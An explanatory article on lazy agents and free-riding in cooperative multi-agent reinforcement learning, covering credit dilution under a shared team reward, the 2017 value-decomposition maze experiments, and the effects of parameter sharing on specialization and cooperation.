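# Lazy agents and free-riding in teams that share one reward

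## One score for the whole team, and three reasons a member may be idle

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment. In cooperative settings the programs form a team, such as robots that clear a warehouse, traffic signals on one road network, or language models that work on a problem together. Designers often train such a team on a single score, and some members end up doing very little. A lazy agent is a trained agent that contributes little while its teammates do the work, whatever the cause. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) used the name for a player in a two-player maze. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) lists lazy agents as a persistent problem in both the older kind of team and teams of language models.

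### Two robots and one score

Two robots, A and B, each have their own shelf of parcels. In every round, each robot either fetches a parcel or waits. A fetch succeeds half the time, and a successful fetch puts one parcel on the belt.

The program that picks a robot's moves is an agent. It observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which training tries to maximize. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each action a probability. Suppose robot A's policy is always to fetch, and robot B's is to fetch in half of the rounds. Exploration means trying actions that the agent does not currently rate best, to find out how good they are. Sunehag and colleagues used a common method in which the agent usually takes the action it rates best, but takes a random one with some small probability.

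The team reward is one score for the whole team, and every member receives it in full. In the warehouse, it is the number of parcels that reach the belt in a round. If one parcel arrives, both robots receive 1, no matter who carried it.

An action value is the average reward that follows an action, including later rewards in tasks that last more than one step. For robot B, fetching has an action value of 1.0, half a parcel from its own work and half from A's. Waiting has a value of 0.5, all from A's work. B does each half the time, so its average is 0.75, which is used as the baseline. An action's advantage is its value minus the baseline, which is +0.25 for fetching and −0.25 for waiting. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

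On these averages, robot B should learn to fetch, but training has to estimate them from single rounds. Suppose B waits and A delivers. The reward is 1, which is 0.25 above the baseline, so training strengthens waiting. This happens in half of the rounds in which B waits. In the other half, A drops its parcel, the reward is 0, and waiting loses 0.75. The average is −0.25, which is correct, and over enough rounds the mistakes cancel. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves the general result that a shared reward pushes every agent in the right direction on average, but each agent's update also depends on chance outcomes from all the others.

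Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each agent's actions contributed to the team's result. A designer who could do it well might reward each robot for its own share and avoid free-riding. A team reward is attractive because the team's result is much easier to score than each agent's share, for example by counting parcels or goals, or by checking whether a final answer is correct.

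Economists met the same difficulty in firms. In a 1972 paper quoted in Kling's *Alchian and Demsetz on Specialization and Firms*, Alchian and Demsetz argued that people working as a team "do not yield identifiable, separate products" that add up to the total, which makes it expensive to measure what each one added. An employer may then measure effort instead. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, a later journal article, distinguishes shares that are hard to measure in practice from shares that nobody could measure because the members' work interacts. The second kind arises when it takes two robots to lift a crate worth one point. Removing either robot loses the whole point, so each seems to have contributed 1, although the team earned only one point in total. Ben-Gal and Tong show that one fixed number per agent can account for the score of every possible subgroup only if the agents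 never interact in this way.

If designers instead write a separate reward for each agent by hand, the agents may maximize their own rewards at the team's expense. Sunehag and colleagues note that hand-shaped rewards are hard to get right even for one agent, and that only a small class of them is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

### How credit thins out as the team grows

With two robots the false lessons cancel quickly. For a larger team, suppose the team reward is the sum of n independent contributions, one per agent, each with variance s² (variance measures how widely a number scatters around its mean). When one agent switches from waiting to fetching, the mean team reward shifts by d. Training has to detect that shift, in effect by comparing the average reward over m rounds of fetching with the average over m rounds of waiting.

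Independent variances add, so the reward in one round has variance n·s². An average over m rounds has variance n·s²/m, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2n·s²/m. The typical random error is the square root of that. If we ask that the shift be at least twice the typical error, then d² must be at least 4 × 2n·s²/m, or

m ≥ 8·n·s²/d².

The 8 depends on how sure we want to be. The rest does not: the number of samples grows as n·s²/d².

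In the warehouse, a fetch that succeeds half the time has variance 0.25, and d is 0.5, so s²/d² is 1 and m is 8n. Two robots therefore need 16 rounds of each action, and a hundred need 800 to make the same decision. The formula overcounts slightly because a waiting robot adds no noise of its own. If robot B's reward counted only its own parcels, n would be 1 and 8 rounds of each action would be enough in a team of any size. Using the average reward per robot instead of the total changes nothing, since the shift and the noise shrink by the same factor. The formula also assumes that the robots' results are independent, which is optimistic. If a jammed belt spoils the round for everyone at once, the variance can grow with the square of the team's size.

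Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the effect in a small congestion game, where each agent places one unit of demand on one of several resources and all agents share the penalty for crowding. The game is simple enough that they could compute the exact direction of improvement and measure how far the estimates from the shared reward scatter around it. The variance of these estimates rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to 5,700 with 1,500. That is about a 640-fold increase for a team 300 times larger, somewhat more than the simple sum predicts.

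Yang and Liu also trained agents to place computing jobs on servers. With two agents, two standard algorithms that learn from the shared reward did about as well as Yang and Liu's method. With five agents, the standard algorithms scored −21.6 and −23.0 against −11.0 for Yang and Liu's method (closer to zero is better), although they had two and a half times as many training episodes. It is hard to say how much of that gap is due to dilution, because Yang and Liu's method is also guided by an engineering model of a well-balanced system.

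Ben-Gal and Tong studied teams of small language models that answer school mathematics problems, with a router that picks one answer to send out. They compared the shared reward with a signal that subtracts an estimate of what the team would have scored without the agent in question. Before training, for one of the roles in the team, that signal was 0.41 times as noisy as the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine.

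Simulated drones show the same ordering. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), the success rate fell sharply on larger grids under a shared reward and fell less under individual rewards. The gap was smaller where tasks were close together and rewards were easy to get.

The argument so far depends on noise. In 2005, Bagnell and Ng proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that a limit remains even without noise. Their worst case has one round and n agents, each with two actions. For each agent, a coin flip decides beforehand which action always earns 1 and which always earns 0. The learner sees only the team's average reward.

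That average can take only n + 1 values, so after m trials there are at most (n + 1)^m possible reward histories, and the learner can end up with at most that many team policies. The coin flips allow 2^n different right answers. Unless m is large enough, there are too few policies to include a good one for every case. To come within 5 percent of the best possible score, the learner needs at least (0.32n − 1.39)/ln(n + 1) trials, a bound that grows linearly with n apart from the logarithm.

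Bagnell and Ng give the example of 100,000 traffic lights, where learning from the global score may take on the order of 100,000 days. This estimate leaves out the formula's constant and logarithm. With them included, the guaranteed minimum is about 2,800 days, or more than seven years. For 100 agents the minimum is 7 trials, compared with the 800 rounds of each action in the warehouse, so noise is probably the main obstacle to learning in a team of moderate size.

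When the learner can see each agent's own reward, the number of trials it needs grows only as log n for n agents. The logarithm arises only because the estimates must be accurate for all the agents at once. Bagnell and Ng assume that each agent directly affects a limited number of neighbours and that the team explores enough. Their learner must also solve the joint planning problem afterwards, which takes a great deal of computation.

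They also tested a simpler version on a simulated ring of computers that crash at random and make their neighbours more likely to crash. A learner that used the global reward needed samples roughly in proportion to the number of machines. One that used only neighbourhood rewards needed about the same number at every size, up to more than 100 machines. But this simple local learner isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for the whole team.

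The problem can also grow faster than linearly. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives an artificial example, again with two actions per agent, in which the chance that a training step goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The number of messages and decisions matters too, since one final reward may have to cover a long series of them in a team of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that uniform credit gives a message that changed the outcome the same weight as routine chatter.

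### Three kinds of idleness

Dilution slows learning. If an agent starts out idle or drifts into idleness, the learning signal may be too weak to get it working before training ends. Dilution does not by itself favour idleness, since noise has no preferred direction.

Dilution is one cause of learning failure, in which the team would do better if a member worked and the member isn't rewarded for resting. In the 2017 maze, the cause was exploration, because one player's attempts to learn got in the other's way.

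An incentive failure requires a penalty for effort that falls only on the agent making the effort. Suppose each fetch adds 0.5 to the team reward but subtracts 0.6 from robot B's own reward for battery wear. Fetching leaves B 0.1 worse off, so a perfectly trained B rests. Robot A would also have gained 0.5 from the fetch, but B's reward doesn't include A's gain. This is free-riding. Ordinary training converges to free-riding in the cooking game of *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), where each agent is penalized for its own steps.

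Idleness can also be efficient, when a member has nothing useful to do. If robot B's shelf is empty, B should wait. Such cases are less obvious when agents can stand in for each other. In an example from Ben-Gal and Tong, two agents answer the same question, and a router sends out agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's otherwise. If both answers are right, removing agent 1 doesn't lower the team's score, so agent 1's contribution is zero, even though its answer was correct and was probably the one sent out. If only agent 1 is right, it contributes 0.8. If only agent 2 is right, agent 1 contributes −0.8, and the team would do better without it.

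An agent can therefore be busy and contribute nothing, so a count of its actions or messages may not match its contribution. One question is also not enough to show that agent 1 is useless. A correct answer from agent 1 can help whenever the other agent is wrong, so its contribution has to be judged across all the tasks the team will meet.

A one-line test tells the three kinds apart: *make the idle member work competently; if the team's score does not rise, the idleness was efficient, and if it does rise, learning failed where the member's own reward rises too and the incentive failed where it falls.*

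Applied to a robot B that always waits, the test gives these results.

| Warehouse | Change in team score when B fetches | Change in B's own reward | Kind of idleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shelves, no private cost | +0.5 | +0.5 | Learning failure |
| Full shelves, each fetch costs B 0.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Incentive failure |
| B's shelf empty, no private cost | 0 | 0 | Efficient |

The test requires B to act competently, because a robot that has never practised will fumble, and that shows only that it has not learned. If A has trained only with a stationary B, B may also block the aisle when it starts moving, and the score may fall. Two robots trained to work side by side would still score higher than the present pair, so a careful tester would let A retrain before measuring the score. Dilution affects the test too, so in a team of a hundred it takes hundreds of rounds to see whether the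 score has risen at all.

Better credit assignment can help a robot that is idle because its learning failed, but not one that incurs a penalty of 0.6 for every fetch. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of that robot's contribution is only 0.5, so it still does better by waiting.

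## A two-player maze in 2017: the first report of lazy agents

Sunehag and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind reported idle players in 2017. Moving carried no penalty, so the idleness can't have been free-riding. The researchers traced it to the way the players learned and proposed a new training method, which raised scores overall but still left a lazy player in one of the hardest tasks.

### The maze and its tasks

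Two players move around a small grid. On each turn, a player can step in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam that only lights up a row of squares. Each player sees a five-by-five window of squares, reaching four squares ahead and two to each side. Much of the time it can't see its teammate, and because the maps are symmetrical, different places often look the same.

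In the Fetch task, both players start on one side of the map and the objects are on the other. The team gets 3 points when a player picks up an object and 5 more when that player drops it off near the start. Either player can then pick up again. The best strategy is to take turns, with one player reaching the pick-up point just as the other gets back to the drop-off point. If they can pass each other without delay, they make two deliveries in the time a player working alone makes one, which doubles the score.

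In Switch, the players start at opposite ends of the map and each must reach a goal at the far end, which is worth one point. If they meet in a narrow corridor, one has to back out. In Checkers, the team gains 10 points when the first player eats an apple and loses 10 when that player eats a lemon. For the second player, the gain and loss are only 1 point. Lemons block the way to the apples, so the second player should clear the lemons and leave the apples to its teammate. Fetch and Switch each have three maps, including one with a single corridor, so with Checkers there are seven tasks.

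Sunehag and colleagues compared three approaches. A central controller sees both windows and chooses both players' actions. Each player has eight actions, so the controller has to learn a value for each of 64 pairs. Independent learners each see one window and learn their own action values from the team reward, as though the teammate were part of the maze. Value decomposition also gives each player its own window and action values, but trains the two sets of values together so that they add up to a value for the team.

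Counting variants, such as players that share weights or exchange information, there were nine designs. Sunehag and colleagues ran each one ten times on every task, for 50,000 episodes (plays of the game). Value decomposition did much better than independent learning or the plain central controller, with or without these additions. A central controller that learned its values as a sum came in between.

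### How one player learns to stay out of the way

Sunehag and colleagues describe laziness as a failure of central control in which one player is active and the other is idle. Their explanation is easiest to follow on the Fetch map with one corridor.

At first both players move more or less at random and seldom reach an object. By luck, player 1 reaches one a few times, and training strengthens the moves that led to the points. Soon player 1 makes regular trips while player 2 still wanders, sometimes into the corridor, where it blocks player 1 and lowers the team's score. Because player 2 is still unskilled, the team scores more when it stands aside, so training teaches it to do that. Player 2 then makes no trips and gets no better at them, so the team continues to score more when it stands aside.

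The players still act at random now and then, but a trip requires many correct steps in a row, which occasional random actions almost never produce.

A competent player 2 would raise the team's score and so its own reward, which makes this a learning failure by the one-line test. Dilution is caused by noise, but here the signal can be perfectly clear. Player 2 still learns to be idle because the signal measures what the player's moves are worth before the player has learned to make them well.

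### The footballer who stops shooting

In a footnote, Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team trained with the number of goals as its reward. Once one player becomes the better scorer, a shot by the other usually turns out worse for the team, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting.

As an invented example, suppose every attack ends in one shot, and the stronger player scores on 40 percent of shots and the weaker on 10 percent. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team's expected goals from that attack drop from 0.4 to 0.1. Training therefore makes the weaker player's shots rarer, and without practice that player stays at 10 percent.

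This is a fault only if a second scorer would be useful. If practice brought the weaker player up to 40 percent, this team would gain nothing, since the stronger player could already score with the same chance. But suppose defenders crowd the stronger player in some attacks, and his chance drops to 20 percent. In each of those attacks, a practised teammate would add 0.2 goals on average by shooting. An unpractised one still loses the team 0.1, so training discourages the shot there too.

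If 1,000 practice shots were enough, and the weaker player took them only when its teammate was crowded, the team would lose at most 100 goals. It would make those up over the next 500 attacks in which the teammate was crowded. A coach would probably accept that loss, but the learning rule strengthens whatever scores better at present, so the weaker player never gets the practice.

The footnote cites Matthew Hausknecht's doctoral thesis. The slides from his thesis defence, *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describe simulated football with two attackers. Against an empty goal, the central controller "utilizes only a single agent". Both attackers were more inclined to take part when their separate networks shared some layers. The gap between them was smallest when they kept separate networks but learned from one shared store of experience.

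So Hausknecht had seen an idle teammate before the problem had a name. The slides don't include the story of the weaker shooter, and the experiment differs from that story in two ways. First, one attacker is enough to score in an empty goal, as Hausknecht points out, so the second may have had little to add. Second, Hausknecht also rewarded getting closer to the ball, kicking it and moving it towards the goal, because a single agent rewarded only for goals never learned even to approach the ball.

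Against one defending player, Hausknecht's attackers still didn't learn to pass. Each relied on its own attacks. Hausknecht calls the scoring rate of the sharing designs reasonably high. A later football paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement*, describes the same work less favorably, saying that agents that learned independently scored alone and unreliably, and that joint learning found no competent policy.

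### Exploration or a small window?

The abstract of the 2017 paper attributes laziness to partial observability, meaning that the players see only part of the maze, but the introduction attributes it to exploration. Two footballers who can see the whole pitch still lose 0.3 goals whenever the weaker one shoots, so exploration can produce a lazy player even when both players can see everything.

Older work also found that learners with a common reward don't always find the best joint behaviour, even when each immediately sees every action the others take. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, a 2005 survey by Panait and Luke, describes two small games devised by Claus and Boutilier in which this happens. In one of them, the climbing game, the agents get the highest reward only when both choose their part of the best pair of actions. If one agent tries its part when the other doesn't, both receive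 a heavy penalty.

But a small window can make the trap worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a half-trained player 2 earns the team 1 point on average when it enters an empty corridor and loses it 2 points when its teammate is inside. The corridor is empty half the time. If player 2 could see the whole corridor, it would learn to enter when the way is clear and get some practice. If it can't tell the two situations apart, it learns one value for both, an average loss of 0.5 points, and stays out altogether.

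Both accounts can therefore be true, if exploration causes the penalty and the small window makes it spread to moments when exploring would do no harm. I would put more weight on exploration, because the central controller saw both players' windows and still left one player idle. But two small windows still leave most of a map out of sight, and Sunehag and colleagues used the same window size throughout, so their experiments don't settle how much each cause contributed.

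### Learning the team's value as a sum

Partial observability clearly hurts independent learners. If player 1 drops off an object out of player 2's sight, player 2 receives 5 points for whatever it was doing, perhaps standing still. Sunehag and colleagues call this a spurious reward and designed value decomposition to deal with it.

The method assumes that the value of a pair of moves is roughly a sum of two parts:

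Q(team) ≈ Q₁(what player 1 has seen, its move) + Q₂(what player 2 has seen, its move)

Each player has a neural network that outputs its own part. After every move, the training program adds the two parts and compares the total with the team reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. It then adjusts both networks to shrink the difference. The program never gives either network the number of points its own player earned. After training, each player picks the move with the highest value in its own part. Those choices also maximize the sum, so the players need no central controller during play.

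An example shows why the sum gives a cleaner signal. Suppose player 1 drops off an object for 5 points in half of a set of moments, while player 2 is always elsewhere and adds nothing. If player 2 learns independently, it receives 5 or 0, and nothing in its own window explains the difference. Its best prediction is 2.5, which is wrong by 2.5 every time. With the sum, player 1's network can predict the 5 points, because it has information about whether player 1 is carrying an object and where the drop point is. If Q₁ is 5 at a drop-off and 0 otherwise, the total is correct with Q₂ at 0, and no error remains to disturb player 2's values.

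*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023) later described this in general terms, saying that an agent gets credit according to how well its own state and action predict the team's return. The 2017 experiments show the effect in a trained Fetch team, where the total value rises before every pick-up and drop-off, but each player's part rises mostly before its own pick-ups and drop-offs.

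The method can't remove noise that no agent can predict from its observations. In the warehouse, robot A can't tell from what it sees which fetches will fail, so A's luck disturbs robot B's values as much as before.

*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) derives the credit the sum assigns when agents choose their actions independently. For two agents, ignoring a constant that doesn't affect the choice of action, each agent's part is the average team value when it takes a given action, minus half the overall average. In the warehouse the overall average is 0.75, so B's part is 1.0 − 0.375 = 0.625 for fetching and 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125 for waiting. The difference of 0.5 is exactly what a fetch by B adds.

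This is close to a difference reward, which is the team reward minus what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The main distinction is that the agents' parts must add up to the whole. If the team receives 1 point whatever anyone does, a difference reward gives each of n agents 0, while the additive split gives each of them 1/n.

A sum also can't represent the value of a task that needs two agents. In the earlier example, two robots must lift a crate together to earn one point. If each robot tries to lift half of the time, the same formula gives each a value of 0.375 for lifting and −0.125 for waiting. Lifting still has the higher value, but the predicted total is 0.75 when both lift, though the true value is 1, and 0.25 when only one lifts, though the true value is 0.

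### A lazy player that value decomposition did not cure

Later papers often give a simpler account. For example, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks*, describe lazy agents as a problem of learning one joint value for the whole team, and present value decomposition and its successors as the solution. Their description of the problem matches the introduction of the 2017 paper, which describes laziness under central control, but their account of the solution leaves out one of that paper's results. On the Fetch map with one corridor, value decomposition without shared weights still produced a lazy agent. The players learned the task only when they also shared weights, so that whatever one learned the other could do too.

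The football example suggests why. Value decomposition compares a player's actions at its current skill level, alongside a teammate who behaves as usual. For the weaker footballer, a shot is still worth 0.3 goals less than a pass, and with less noise in the signal, that player may stop shooting sooner. Better credit assignment can correct a player that has mistaken its teammate's points for its own, but the weaker footballer's problem is a lack of practice.

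This may also explain why the method did well elsewhere. On maps with more room, a clumsy player gets in the way less often, so exploring carries a smaller penalty, and spurious rewards are probably the larger obstacle. Sunehag and colleagues didn't test that explanation separately.

### Laziness before 2017

The word was in use at least twelve years earlier. Panait and Luke wrote in 2005 that when some learners do most of a task, it might help to reward them specially "or to punish others for laziness". They added that rewarding each agent only for its own work discourages laziness, but gives agents no reason to help one another and may make them greedy. They didn't report an experiment with a lazy agent or explain how one arises.

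In their example of greed, two robots gather items on the far side of a narrow bridge, and each is rewarded for its own speed. When they reach the bridge together, neither has a reason to let the other go first. On Fetch's one-corridor map, by contrast, both players shared one reward, and the lazy player gave way and never took its turn.

Panait and Luke drew on experiments by the roboticist Tucker Balch that compared team rewards with individual ones. In *Learning Roles* (1997), Balch trained teams of four simulated footballers against a team with a fixed, hand-written strategy. Under the team reward, every player gained a point when the team scored and lost one when it conceded. Under the individual reward, only the player closest to the ball gained or lost the point.

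Teams with a shared reward won by about 6 goals to 4 on average, while those with individual rewards lost by about 4 to 6. All ten individually rewarded teams ended up with four identical forwards, since a goalkeeper would have received penalties but never a reward. All ten teams with a shared reward divided the work among one forward, one or two goalkeepers and one or two players who always tried to get behind the ball. Most of these players would look lazy if judged only by their shots. Balch didn't measure what each player contributed, but the result shows that a team reward can support useful work that an individual reward would punish.

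Collecting objects gave the opposite result. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (1999), Balch had teams of up to eight simulated robots pick up coloured objects and carry them to matching bins. Robots rewarded for their own deliveries did as well as the best hand-written team. When every robot was rewarded for every delivery, teams did worst and the robots in them differed most in behaviour. Balch suggested that the results differed because football needs several players, who benefit from different roles, whereas one robot can collect objects alone.

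Some of that variety may have been idleness. The robots began with random policies, and a robot that settled into a useless routine still received a reward whenever a teammate delivered an object. But Balch doesn't mention laziness in either paper, and reports each team's total but not how many objects each robot carried.

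## Teams that share one neural network

In parameter sharing, all agents use one neural network and so share its weights. The network takes in each agent's own observations and returns that agent's action, and training adjusts the weights using every agent's experience. On the one-corridor Fetch map, value decomposition alone left a lazy player, and the players learned the task only when they also shared weights.

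Designers mostly have agents share one network to save data and computing time. In *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption* (2026), for instance, every hub of a freight network uses the same policy, so a team with 20 hubs would get 20 times as much training data for that policy from each simulated episode. As a side effect, sharing can make agents either more or less lazy.

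### Why identical players can't split into a worker and an idler

Sunehag and colleagues describe the relevant property as agent invariance. Let h be the list of what each player has seen and done so far, π(h) the list of the players' action probabilities, and p any reshuffling of the players. A team is agent invariant if, for every p,

π(p(h)) = p(π(h)).

If the players on a team share all their weights, and the network gets nothing besides a player's history that could identify the player, then each player's behaviour depends only on its history. Two players who swapped histories would also swap behaviour.

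Suppose two players have identical histories. Swapping them changes nothing, so the left side is π(h). The right side is π(h) with the two players' action probabilities exchanged. The two sides can be equal only if both players have the same probabilities. If one player fetches with probability 0.9, so does the other. One may happen to fetch while the other waits, but they can't consistently divide the work that way.

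Sharing a network also removes the trap in the maze, where player 2 stood aside because it was clumsy and so didn't improve. Player 1's successful trips now change the weights that player 2 uses, so once player 1 can make the trip from a given spot, player 2 can make it from the same spot. Hausknecht gave a similar explanation for the two football attackers, saying that sharing makes their policies more alike, which can help all agents learn the task.

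The guarantee is limited because two players seldom have identical histories. A shared network can learn to make the nearer player fetch while the other stands still. The players in the 2017 maze also had networks with a memory of earlier steps, so a chance event early in an episode could in principle make them behave differently for the rest of it. Invariance only rules out player 2 being idle *because* it is player 2. If the starting places are random, each player will get the idle position about equally often. A tally over many episodes would then show two equally busy players, even if every episode had one idle player.

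### Copies that want the same job

Sometimes one player should wait. Suppose two warehouse robots reach a narrow aisle with identical views, and the team earns a point if exactly one of them goes in. If they share a network, each independently goes in with the same probability q, so the chance that exactly one does is 2q(1 − q), which is at most 0.5. With separate networks, one robot can learn to go and the other to wait, so the team earns the point every time.

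*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a version of this for any even number n of agents. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the team succeeds only if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other. The best shared policy is a fair coin toss, which earns 2/2ⁿ of what separate policies can earn. That is 1/2 for two agents, 1/8 for four and 1/512 for ten. The proof covers only a single choice by agents that have nothing to tell them apart. Over several rounds, agents with a memory could do better, since two that happened to choose differently could each stick to their choice.

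Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) show similar crowding in football in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Players that share a network all compete for the ball, because agents with similar observations tend to pick similar actions. All the players are active, but the second and third to reach the ball may add nothing.

Sharing a network also hurt performance in the 2017 Checkers task, where an apple or a lemon counts for ten times as much when the first player eats it. If we ignore later rewards and assume that both players come across apples equally often and see the same picture when they do, the right value for eating an apple is 10 for the first player and 1 for the second. The best prediction for a shared network that can't distinguish the players is 5.5, which is off by 4.5 every time. For lemons it predicts −5.5 instead of −10 and −1. The second player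 is then too inclined to eat apples, each of which would earn the team 9 more points if left for the first player, and too reluctant to clear the lemons in the way. Sunehag and colleagues attribute the harm to the tenfold difference in rewards. Adding the player's identity to the network's input would let it distinguish the two, but the same weights would still have to produce values ten times as large for one player as for the other.

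### A label for each player

The usual workaround is to add a signal that identifies the agent, as Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) note in *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Sunehag and colleagues call this role information. In their mazes, they attached a list to every observation, with a 1 in the player's own position and a 0 in the other player's. A team with role information is only conditionally agent invariant, meaning that two players behave alike if they have both the same history and the same role.

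Role information makes a permanently lazy player possible again, since the network can learn to stand still whenever its input is "player 2". That didn't happen in the 2017 experiments. The players with shared weights and role information learned one-corridor Fetch perfectly. On Switch, where one player has to back out of the corridor, they did better than players with only shared weights.

One reason may be that a label has little influence on a shared network. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this with two games, one that rewards the team when its members choose different actions and one that rewards it when they choose the same action. Agents could see what everyone had done in earlier rounds. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs, where 1 is the best possible.

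| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose differently | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Choose alike | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

When agents had to choose different actions, the shared network scored one divided by the number of agents. With 16 agents, labelling them roughly doubled that score, but separate networks scored much higher, at 0.64. When agents had to choose the same action, separate networks did almost as badly.

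Tessera and colleagues trace the trouble with labels to conflicting updates. When two agents see the same thing but need different actions, training pushes the same weights in opposite directions. In the "choose differently" game, a network that received only the label did better than one that also received observations, and it had almost no conflicting updates. Most tasks require observations, so they used a second network that takes only the label as input and generates separate policy weights for each agent. In a task where four agents must spread out, this method performed as well as separate networks, while the ordinary shared network with labels performed poorly even with longer training.

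Enlarging a shared network is apparently not enough to make agents behave differently when they need to. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a colour that it couldn't see and rewarded it for moving to the landmark of that colour. A shared network with labels had all the information it needed, yet its results fell sharply with as few as three colours. Enlarging the network in step with the number of colours didn't solve the problem.

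Labels also become less useful in larger teams. In simulated battles from the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit, *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that labels helped teams of five and eight identical soldiers. They didn't help a team of 27 or a team of mixed units, and even slowed training.

If a label can barely make two copies choose different actions when the team needs them to, it probably can't easily make one copy work and the other rest. The same weakness would protect against laziness but also make it harder for agents to specialize in useful ways. None of these experiments measured how much each agent contributed, so this is a guess.

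### Sharing some of the weights

Christianos and colleagues compare a team of robots to restaurant staff. Cooks can share what they learn about chopping, but cooks and waiters have little to teach each other. The researchers' method therefore groups similar agents before training begins. The agents first act at random, while a model learns to represent each agent by a few numbers that help predict what that agent will see next and what reward it will get. Agents with similar numbers then share a network.

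In a simulated warehouse, eight robots of two types were each rewarded only for their own deliveries. Groups that each shared a network scored 20.9, compared with 10.4 for one network with labels, 0.6 for one network without labels, and 0.3 for separate networks. Deliveries are so rare at first that a robot with its own network has almost nothing to learn from. If an untrained robot makes one delivery in 1,000 episodes, four robots sharing a network will have an example to learn from about every 250 episodes.

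Only one of their tasks used a team reward, a StarCraft battle with seven marines, two marauders and a medical unit. Separate networks scored 72, a shared network without labels 129, one with labels 168, and the groups 179. Christianos and colleagues were surprised that even full sharing beat separate networks. They suggest that the units may need to act alike, for example by attacking the same target, and that sharing may help agents work out their own contributions to a team reward. Idle units could also explain the separate networks' low score, but the totals can't show whether any units were idle.

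Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping can't separate agents that have the same abilities and rewards but should take different roles. This limitation matters for laziness because it applies to identical robots that share one team reward. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes periodically measuring how much the agents differ during training and regrouping them accordingly, which could pick up roles that emerge later.

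Li and colleagues instead gave each footballer a small network of its own on top of the shared one. An action's value is the sum of the shared and individual parts, and a penalty keeps the individual part small unless it is useful. They also gave the team a bonus for mutual information between each player's identity and its path, which measures how well an observer could identify a player from its movements.

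In a simple maze, four players start in a central room and collect dots from four outer rooms. The individual parts mostly guided the players to different rooms, and the shared part mostly guided the search inside them. The method also beat the existing ones in three football scenarios and on four very hard StarCraft maps, with five training runs each, but brought no gain on two easier maps. In one football scenario, a version with labels instead of individual networks did worse than a standard value-decomposition method. Taking out the penalty also removed much of the gain, so too much difference between players was harmful.

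The bonus doesn't distinguish a specialist from an idler. With two players, mutual information is at most one bit, which is reached when the path always identifies the player. A team in which one player always works and the other always stands still earns the full bit. Only the team reward discourages this. In the matches that Li and colleagues recorded, the players without the ball did useful work, such as drawing defenders away. On one StarCraft map, a soldier left its five teammates and lured most of the 24 enemies after it. It died, but this gave the others time to destroy a small group of enemies.

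### When every copy gives up

Robots that share a network can also pick up bad habits from each other's experience. Suppose the team gains a point for each parcel delivered and loses one for each parcel dropped, and an untrained robot drops three in four. Each fetch then loses the team half a point on average, so training discourages fetching. Two robots that share a network will either both learn to fetch or both stop, whereas with separate networks one may become skilled by luck and carry on while its teammate idles.

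Private costs can have the same effect. In the earlier example, a fetch adds 0.5 to the team's reward and subtracts 0.6 from the reward of the robot that does it. Each robot gets 0.4 if both fetch and 0 if neither does. If only one fetches, it gets −0.1 and the other gets 0.5. A robot therefore gets 0.1 more by resting, whatever the other does. If training scores each action by the reward of the robot that took it, the shared policy drifts towards resting, and both robots end up with 0.

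This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The robots' payoffs, multiplied by 2.5, match those of a game that Weng and Lee (2026) used in several tests in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They placed 900 agents on a grid, and each played against its four neighbours. All the agents used one network, but each received the average of its own four payoffs, so this is a social dilemma and not a team with a single reward. The agents trained for 95,000 steps, exploring less and less, and Weng and Lee then measured cooperation over 5,000 steps without learning. They repeated every setting 30 times.

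The more the agents explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards. Training settled stably on a network that assigned almost the same value to cooperating and defecting. Weng and Lee argue that each agent's random moves disturb its neighbours' results, and that all of this experience goes into the same weights. The agents also couldn't tell whether a neighbour had defected on purpose or was only exploring. When the network was given both the current level of exploration and how far training had progressed, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased.

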